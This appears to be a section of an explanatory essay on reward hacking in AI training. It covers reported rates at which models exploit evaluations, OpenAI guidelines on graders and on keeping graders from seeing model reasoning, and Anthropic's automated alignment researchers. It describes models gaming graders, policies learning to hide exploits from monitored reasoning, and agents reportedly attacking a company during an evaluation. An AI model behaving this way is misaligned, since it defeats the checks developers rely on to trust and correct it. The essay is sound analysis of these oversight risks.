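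In December 2026, Gray Swan, an outside startup that tests AI systems, measured how often models exploited gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task, across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays TechCrunch's coverage, gives these rates.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
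| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Companies with similar technical resources evidently get very different results, so frequent reward hacking is not unavoidable in current models. However, the figures compare developers at one point in time, so they can't show whether any developer improved from one model generation to the next. A low average can also hide frequent cheating in a few scenarios. For example, a model that cheated 20% of the time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 would have an average rate of 0.8%.

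### How developers maintain graders now

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The guidelines center on a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe enough to start. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said they could not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

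Several of the guidelines concern graders, the programs and models that score a policy's work. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding exploits. They should clean up training tasks with AI agents and human reviewers, and adjust graders so that attempts to exploit a task lose reward. They should also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set levels at which training must stop.

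The guidelines add that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalizes reasoning that mentions an exploit, the policy can learn to keep using the exploit without mentioning it, and people monitoring the reasoning lose that warning. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

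*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports OpenAI's recommendation that developers be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including to generate data or grade other models, so that they can remove the effects. Without this tracing, a flawed judge's errors could persist in models trained on its labels long after developers replaced the judge. The guidelines also call for several senior managers, each able to veto the training run, to review every safety case.

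By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which acknowledged that this slowed releases. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on isolating the model. OpenAI evidently does not expect its graders to be free of exploits, and these measures limit the damage a policy can do if it finds one.

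OpenAI has also tried to improve behavior in general instead of patching exploits one at a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers added a small share of training conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved over a baseline on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas including reward hacking, deception and sycophancy. Training only on health conversations also improved its results on reward hacking. This is some evidence that exploits share causes, at least on the policy's side, but the training leaves the judge as exploitable as before.

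In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each look for ways to repair one kind of alignment failure. Each one searches the literature, proposes a training method, applies it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and revises it based on the model's score on safety benchmarks. Methods that noticeably harmed the model's general abilities were rejected, and methods that copied behavior from a stronger model were not allowed.

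This search also optimizes against a judge, the benchmark, so it can overoptimize too. Anthropic therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark that the search had not used, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. It reports that the methods worked on these tests for all ten failures, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison probably favors the automated researchers, because they could test and revise their methods many times, while the 28 people who contributed ideas could not.

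If repairs become this fast, developers could complete far more rounds than in any of the experiments on hardened judges. However, the automated search needs a benchmark that already detects the failure, so it would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery until someone had decided to measure flattery.

### Why release histories are weak evidence

The production record is good evidence that patching is routine and that new exploits keep appearing after earlier repairs. It is much weaker evidence about whether exploits are becoming harder to find. A new model may hack rewards less often because the judge is better, but also because the training tasks are cleaner, the model recognizes tests, or the policy is more capable and needs to cheat less. Companies usually change all of these between releases and don't keep a version in which only the judge differs. The comparisons by Bai and colleagues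 and in the trait-training experiment are exceptions, but neither measured how hard the judge was to exploit.

Companies also choose what to publish. The public learned about GPT-4o's flattery because the update had already reached users, but exploits that developers find and fix during training may never appear in a report. The number of known exploits is therefore a poor guide to the number of repairs. A company could make the record much more informative by keeping its old judges, training the same policy against each one, and comparing how far training could go before quality began to fall.

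No developer is known to train a model on a judge of idealized approval. The closest current practice is to score answers against written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those documents describe how an assistant should behave, and the people who wrote them can explain what they meant or rewrite a passage that leads to bad results. OpenAI's principles already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its GPT-4o update, so it could recognize the behavior as a failure within days. If a value judge overrated an appealing but bad future, developers would have no such text to check the judgment against, and users would have no experience of that future to report.
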